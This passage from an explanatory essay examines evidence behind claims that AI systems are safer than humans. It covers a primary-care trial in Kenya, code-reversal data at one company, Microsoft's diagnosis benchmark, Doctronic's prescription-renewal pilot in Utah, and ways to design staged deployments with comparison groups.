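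Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a larger test of patients' health in the same network (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer didn't.

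Those raw figures were slightly worse with the tool, but after the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with it. The adjustment matters because they had randomised officers instead of patients, so clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whatever the officer does, the raw comparison mixes the tool's effect with the clinic's. Within individual clinics, the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of 16. But the 95% interval for the adjusted odds ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failures.

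The reviewers again rated the notes better with AI, and the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with it. An analyst who counts errors in notes would conclude that the tool makes care safer, but the count of failed treatments doesn't support that conclusion.

Both studies could be right if most errors do no harm that shows up within two weeks. Even if every failed treatment in the trial had resulted from a treatment error, the earlier study's 13% reduction in errors would prevent only about 2.6 failures per 1,000 patients. By the sample-size formula for trials, detecting a difference that small would take about 46,000 patients in each group, and more than that because patients of the same officer resemble one another. The researchers cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than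 100,000 patients.

The trial also shows why a tool and the person using it need separate error rates. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 (4.2%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. That rate covers only the alerts the tool raised and leaves out problems it failed to notice. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and treatment failure measures what they did with the advice.

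Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Officers in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share what they learned, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. Penda also audits its care regularly, so the tool had less room to improve care than it would in a clinic with weaker supervision.

### More code and more reversals

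The number of patients stayed about the same in both medical studies, so a lower harm rate would also have meant less harm. When AI increases the amount of work, total harm can rise even if the rate falls.

The company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly changes per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. The number of active developers also grew, so total changes rose 3.1-fold.

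As a rough sign of quality, the researchers counted reversals, which are changes that undo an earlier change. The share of changes that were reversals fell slightly. But for a developer who used AI as heavily as developers did in April 2026, they estimate that reversals rose 1.4-fold, while all changes rose 1.8-fold. The same reversals give different trends depending on the denominator:

| Unit of exposure | Growth per developer | Reversals per unit |
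|---|---|---|
| Developer-month | none | 40% more |
| Code change | 1.8-fold | 22% fewer |
| Line of code changed | 2.25-fold | 38% fewer |

The total number of reversals also matters to the company. If reversals per change fell by 22% or less, a 3.1-fold rise in changes would mean 2.4 to 3.1 times as many reversals a month as in early 2025.

Reversals are a weak measure of harm because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. If they miss faults that people would have caught, the rate of reversals could have fallen because a smaller share of faults was noticed.

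Another possible measure, bug fixes, moved the other way, rising 2.6-fold per developer and 44% per change. He and his colleagues can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired new AI-written code, which would mean AI made the software worse, or old faults that developers finally had time for, which would mean AI made it better.

Comparing AI-written changes directly with the rest can't establish whether AI makes code more likely to be reversed. Changes with the company's AI label were about 6 percentage points less likely to be reversals, but the label doesn't show whether AI wrote the code being reversed. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and what to use it for. Conditions at the company were unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending and many new projects, so output probably grew more than it would at most firms.

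### Replaced work and new work

Whether more output means more harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Some AI tasks replace work that people would have done, and others are new. If a is the AI system's harm rate per task, h is the human rate and u is the rate of harm when nobody does the task, then

change in total harm = replaced tasks × (a − h) + new tasks × (a − u)

Suppose a software team makes 1,000 changes a month, 10 of which cause an outage. With AI it makes 2,100 changes a month, and 8 in every 1,000 cause an outage, so the rate ratio is 0.8. On the 1,000 changes the team would have made anyway, AI prevents 2 outages. The other 1,100 changes are new, and leaving them undone would have caused no outages, so they add 8.8 outages. The team now has about 17 outages a month instead of 10. The total would not rise if the rate ratio were at most 1/2.1, or about 0.48.

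The additional outages may still be worth it, since the new features presumably have some value. But comparing them with a human baseline can't justify them, because no human was going to write that code. The outages have to be weighed against what the new code achieves, which He and colleagues note their data don't measure.

Leaving a task undone can also cause harm. In the tenancy example, advice from the chatbot causes harm in 8% of cases, advice from a specialist in 4%, and going without help in 25%. If 1,000 tenants use the chatbot instead of a specialist, there are 40 more harmful outcomes. If another 1,000 use it instead of going without help, there are 170 fewer. The chatbot therefore prevents 130 harmful outcomes overall, even though its harm rate is twice the specialists' rate. If 5,000 tenants switched from specialists instead of 1,000, the chatbot would cause 30 more harmful outcomes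 overall.

The result therefore depends on how many tasks fall into each group, which usage logs don't show. A company's records can show that a developer wrote 44 changes in a month, but not which ones they would have written without AI. In He and colleagues' data, managers had the largest increase after adopting AI, at about 86%. The researchers think AI let managers who had written little code contribute more, which suggests that much of their output was new. For most of the other developers, the split is unknown.

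## Testing claims that an AI system is safer than human work

A company that calls its AI system safer than people could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test claim | The system makes fewer errors on a set of cases | The same cases and information for both sides, people with the relevant skill, and graders who don't know whose answer they are reading |
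| Rate claim | The system causes fewer observed harms per task in use | Counts of harms and tasks, a matched human baseline, equal reporting, and enough time for harms to appear |
| Total claim | Harm falls overall once people adopt the system | A comparison of similar places with and without the system, including any additional work it brings |
| Tail claim | A very large loss becomes less likely | The number of independent trials, the faults that all copies share, and the limits on how far one failure can spread |

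A system can do better than people on a test and still do worse in use. Suppose a program gets 2% of test cases wrong and clerks get 4% wrong. In the office, one case in ten is of an unusual kind that the test left out, and the program gets 30% of those wrong while the clerks get 5% wrong. The program's overall error rate is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, compared with 4.1% for the clerks.

A lower rate of harm doesn't guarantee less total harm, because the system may also increase the amount of work, as in the example of the software team whose outages rose even though each change was safer. Even if average harm falls, the chance of disaster can rise if all copies of the system share a rare fault.

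Waymo's injury-crash figures are the best-supported rates claimed for an AI system, but they are little help in judging the risk of a fault that every car shares. Claims about knowledge work usually have much weaker evidence.

### What some recent claims count

In June 2025, King and Nori announced in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnosis system had a success rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* quotes Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, calling the company's AI for prescription renewals in Utah "infinitely safer than a human doctor". In October 2025, OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that looks for security flaws in code, and reported that it had found 92% of the known and deliberately planted flaws in a test.

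The table gives the basis for each claim. Its last row covers the company that told its engineers to double their output with AI, because a drop in reversals there could support a claim that AI-written code is safer.

| System | Event counted | Denominator | Human baseline | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's diagnosis system | Wrong final diagnosis | 304 difficult published cases | 21 generalists, on 56 of the cases | None |
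| Doctronic's prescription renewals | A physician disagrees with the AI | Renewal requests over five months | None, since physicians are the judges | No fixed period |
| OpenAI's Aardvark | Missed security flaw | Known and planted flaws | None given | None |
| AI-written code at one company | Reversed code change | All code changes | Work by the same developers with less AI | Up to April 2026 |

### Diagnosing difficult cases

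In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive puzzles. The player starts with a few sentences about a patient, asks questions or orders tests, and commits to a diagnosis. One language model has the case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the original article doesn't mention, the model makes up a plausible result. Another model grades the final diagnosis.

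Microsoft's system has a single language model play five doctors, one of whom looks for reasons the leading diagnosis might be wrong. In its most accurate setting, it solved 85.5% of the cases. The physicians averaged 19.9%, and the best reached 41%. The system's error rate was 14.5%, compared with the physicians' average of 80.1%, which is a rate ratio of 0.18, or an 82% reduction.

Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for injury crashes, based on real injuries over more than 200 million miles. Microsoft's figure is based on wrong answers to puzzles that a journal chose partly for their difficulty, and none of the answers was used to treat a patient.

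Some features of the comparison were fair to the physicians. They attempted only the 56 newest cases, but AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set, so the difference in cases probably didn't favour Microsoft's system. Most of the newest cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the system probably hadn't memorised the answers.

The choice of physicians matters more, because all 21 were generalists who worked alone, without search engines or reference works. In a hospital they would refer many of these patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or with a whole team. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system should compare it with a team, because the hospital already has one.

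Whether the system saved money depends on its setting. King and Nori write that it was both more accurate and cheaper than the physicians, who ordered tests worth $2,963 per case. One setting cost about $2,400 per case and solved 80% of the cases, while the setting that solved 85.5% cost $7,184.

The largest gap is that every patient in the test was ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who didn't have one. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a disease this hard to recognise. Doctors find 2 of them and wrongly diagnose such a disease in 1% of the other patients, making about 108 errors in total. The system finds 8 or 9 but raises a false alarm for 5% of the others, making about 501 errors, more than four times as many as the doctors. These false-alarm rates are invented, and the system's real rate could be lower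 than the doctors'.

The test supports only the narrow claim that, on difficult published cases, the system named the right disease about four times as often as generalists working alone. King and Nori themselves say that the system needs testing on everyday cases and is "not yet approved for clinical use".

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

"Infinitely safer" would mean a rate ratio of zero, so the AI would have to cause no harm at all. As evidence, Doctronic gave the state a comparison of its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which includes the company's proposal, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care is different work from renewing a prescription.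 Agreement with doctors also can't show that the AI is safer, because a system that always agreed with them would only be as safe as they are.

The pilot itself provides better evidence. It covers 191 common medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, and excludes controlled substances. Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, and every decision for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

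Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages. Out of every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended renewing 720, and the first physician to review them agreed with about 655.
- A second physician looked at the other 65. At least one of the two physicians approved about 698 of the 720, which leaves 22 that neither approved.
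- The AI declined to renew the remaining 280. Physicians thought it had been overly cautious in about 87 of those cases.

The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the disputed cases. If the first physician had approved a dangerous renewal, nobody would have checked it again. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

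In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This useful baseline suggests that the AI's judgement is about as good as the reviewers', but it can't show that the AI is better.

Utah has a denominator, which most regulators of AI lack, because Doctronic must report every month how many renewals its system accepted and refused. The numerator, the count of harms, is weaker because the company only has to report harm from a renewal if it "becomes aware" of it. A patient who goes to hospital and doesn't mention the AI may never be counted. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on the pilot's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that most measures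 of benefit would come in later phases.

A physician had to authorise every renewal in this phase, so even a complete record of harm would describe the AI and a physician together. The state's finding that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy, also covers both.

Comparing the AI with clinicians requires knowing how often ordinary prescription renewals go wrong. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, so the baseline may be less careful than critics imagine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also considers the AI's access to medical records alongside the information clinicians usually have. But the American College of Physicians (ACP) argues that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.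 A fair count of errors would therefore include warning signs the AI or the clinician missed, as well as drugs that should not have been renewed.

The pilot may also end too soon to count some harms. It lasts 12 months, and the final report is due within 30 days of its end. A patient who gets a 90-day supply in the last two months could still be taking the pills when the company submits its report. The medical board worries about patients who stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years.

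For now, the results support only the statement that Doctronic's physicians usually agreed with the AI about which prescriptions to renew.

### Safer code

OpenAI's figure for Aardvark means that it missed 8% of the flaws in the test. Unless human reviewers check the same code, nobody can tell whether they would miss more or fewer. The figure also doesn't show how many false alarms the agent raised, and developers who receive too many may start ignoring real warnings. The planted flaws may not be as hard to find as the ones attackers use. The figure supports only the claim that Aardvark finds most flaws of the kinds OpenAI tested.

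The company study is based on real use and estimated a 22% fall in reversals per code change. This appears to support a claim about rates, but the fall may partly reflect faults that went unnoticed because human review became rarer.

The delay before developers notice faults could also explain part of the fall in the reversal rate. If they typically took three months to notice a fault, and output doubled every year, the delay alone would make the rate look 16% lower (1 − 2^(−0.25) ≈ 0.16). Most reversals probably come much sooner, but a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

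The total claim fails on the same data, since total reversals probably more than doubled. A count of reversals at one company can't test a tail claim, which would need other evidence, such as how many products contain the same AI-written flaw. The data support only the rate claim that developers at one company undid a slightly smaller share of their changes.

### A rating of "low" risk

Developers of the most advanced models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In February 2025, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "low", on a scale that then ran from low to critical. OpenAI based the rating largely on hacking puzzles, and the model solved too few of them to suggest that it would help attackers much.

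The "low" rating was a judgement based on tests and argument. It had no count of attacks, no denominator and no follow-up period. It also made no comparison with people, so it did not mean the system was safer than a human.

The argument behind such a rating assumes that the testers brought out the best the model can do, that the puzzles resemble the work of a real attack, that users can't add much to the model's abilities through better tools or further training, and that the people defending real systems can cope with the remaining threat. If an expert is 95% sure of each of these four assumptions, and they are independent, she can be only 81% sure that all of them hold (0.95^4). If one failed, the risk might still be low, but the tests would no longer show that it was.

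Such judgements are still necessary, since nobody should wait for enough catastrophic attacks to calculate a rate. These judgements are more useful when the developer states which findings would change the rating.

OpenAI later said that undesired replies about mental health were very rare in real use. Unlike a rating, that statement describes a rate, and OpenAI could have published the number.

### Acting without a rate

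Doctronic's founders argue that waiting for proof is itself dangerous because, they say, 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed. They wrote that "the status quo is the biggest risk" in a blog post quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

That figure is far larger than the number of deaths the AI could prevent. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so its share would be about 375 a year. Some of those people can't afford the medicine, and others take drugs that the pilot excludes. The argument is still serious, because even a small fraction of 375 deaths would matter, and a patient who would otherwise go weeks without a drug may be better off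 with an imperfect system.

An expected-value calculation can support launching early. Suppose a tool would prevent 100 deaths a year if it works as hoped and cause 40 if it doesn't. Launching it now would reduce expected deaths if the chance that it works is above 40 / (100 + 40), or about 29%. With these figures, requiring 95% confidence before launch would lead to more deaths on average. The weakness of this argument is that the figures usually come from the company that wants to launch.

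Opponents put the burden of proof on whoever deploys the system. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it began. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the five-member board overseeing the pilot includes no doctors. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he doesn't oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

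The burden also falls on the company for practical reasons. It chooses whether to launch, holds the logs and earns the money, while patients bear the harm. If the company doesn't look for harm, its record will show none, whether or not the system is safe.

Suppose the AI handled 2,000 renewals and 1 in 500 led to serious harm, so four patients were harmed. If each case had a 20% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that none did would be 41% (0.8^4). A lack of reports to the regulator is therefore a poor check on safety, and a lack of lawsuits is equally poor. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled who is accountable for the AI's mistakes, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

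Hardly anyone counts the errors in doctors' routine renewals either. It would be inconsistent to treat missing data as proof of danger for the AI and as proof of safety for the doctor. But it is reasonable to hold the AI to a higher standard, because doctors have already had years of training and examinations. A fault in the software can also reach everyone who uses it, while one doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients.

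The amount of proof demanded of an AI system should depend on what happens to people without it, how serious its mistakes could be and how quickly someone could switch it off. In October, Utah let a company called Nolla Health use AI to issue new prescriptions for acne treatments. The pilot covers only eight creams and gels, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A wrongly renewed heart drug could do far more damage, even though issuing new prescriptions sounds riskier than renewing old ones. Going ahead without a known rate of harm is therefore easier to defend for the acne treatments, provided that somebody keeps records from which a rate could later be calculated.

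### Staged deployment with a comparison group

The practical middle course is to launch on a small scale, log every case, and compare users' outcomes with those of similar people who didn't use the system. Utah's pilots already do some of this. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will review Nolla's prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, and will then review at least 10% each month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a similar plan for August AI, whose system will authorise refills.

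A record with no dangerous errors is stronger evidence of safety when more cases have been reviewed. If physicians checked one renewal for each of Doctronic's first 1,250 patients and found none dangerous, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous renewals at 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare describes the company's next phase as a review of a 10% sample. If physicians checked one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and for 100 of the next 1,000, and again found none dangerous, they would have checked 350 renewals and the upper bound would be 0.86%.

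Spot checks are even worse at finding rare mistakes. If 1 renewal in 500 is dangerous and the AI handles 1,000 a month, two a month will be dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them, so a reviewer would take about ten months on average to see one. By then, about 20 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

Reviews also can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would have without the AI. That requires a comparison group. The state could randomly assign eligible volunteers either to the AI or to ordinary renewal with some help in reaching a clinician. It would follow both groups for the same time through hospital and pharmacy records, which don't depend on patients knowing that the AI made a mistake. Before starting, it would decide which harms to count, how long to follow patients and which results would stop or expand the program.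 It would also log refusals, human overrides and the software version, since an update could change the harm rate partway through.

If randomising individual patients is impractical, clinics can adopt the system in a random order, and those that haven't yet adopted it serve as the comparison. Keeping a small comparison group after the full launch can also show whether a later update makes the system worse.

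This approach has drawbacks. Some people wait for a system that may help them. Human review can cost more than the work it checks. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, so if a physician's review cost $8, the company would lose money on each reviewed renewal and have a strong reason to want the reviews to end. Detailed logs hold private medical information, and a company may fear that they will be used against it in court. The developer may also replace the model before the results arrive.

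Staged deployment doesn't support claims about rare failures either. Treating a few thousand patients can't reveal a fault that occurs once in a century, but limiting the number of patients caps how many people such a fault could harm while the limit is in place.

The main drawback of such a trial is the number of participants it needs. If 1% of patients had a serious drug-related problem within 90 days of an ordinary prescription renewal, a trial would need about 6,300 patients in each group to reliably detect that the AI had halved the rate. With 1,250 in each group, it could reliably detect an increase only if the rate more than doubled.

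Utah officials have listed clinical trials as one of four models for long-term regulation of medical AI, and have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. If each proposal needed a trial with two groups of 6,300 people, the trials would need about 500,000 participants, roughly one in seven Utah residents. Utah would have to save such trials for the systems that could do the most harm, or share them with other states. Doctronic's founders are already talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri, and if those states agreed on the same outcomes and follow-up time, they could combine their patients in one trial.
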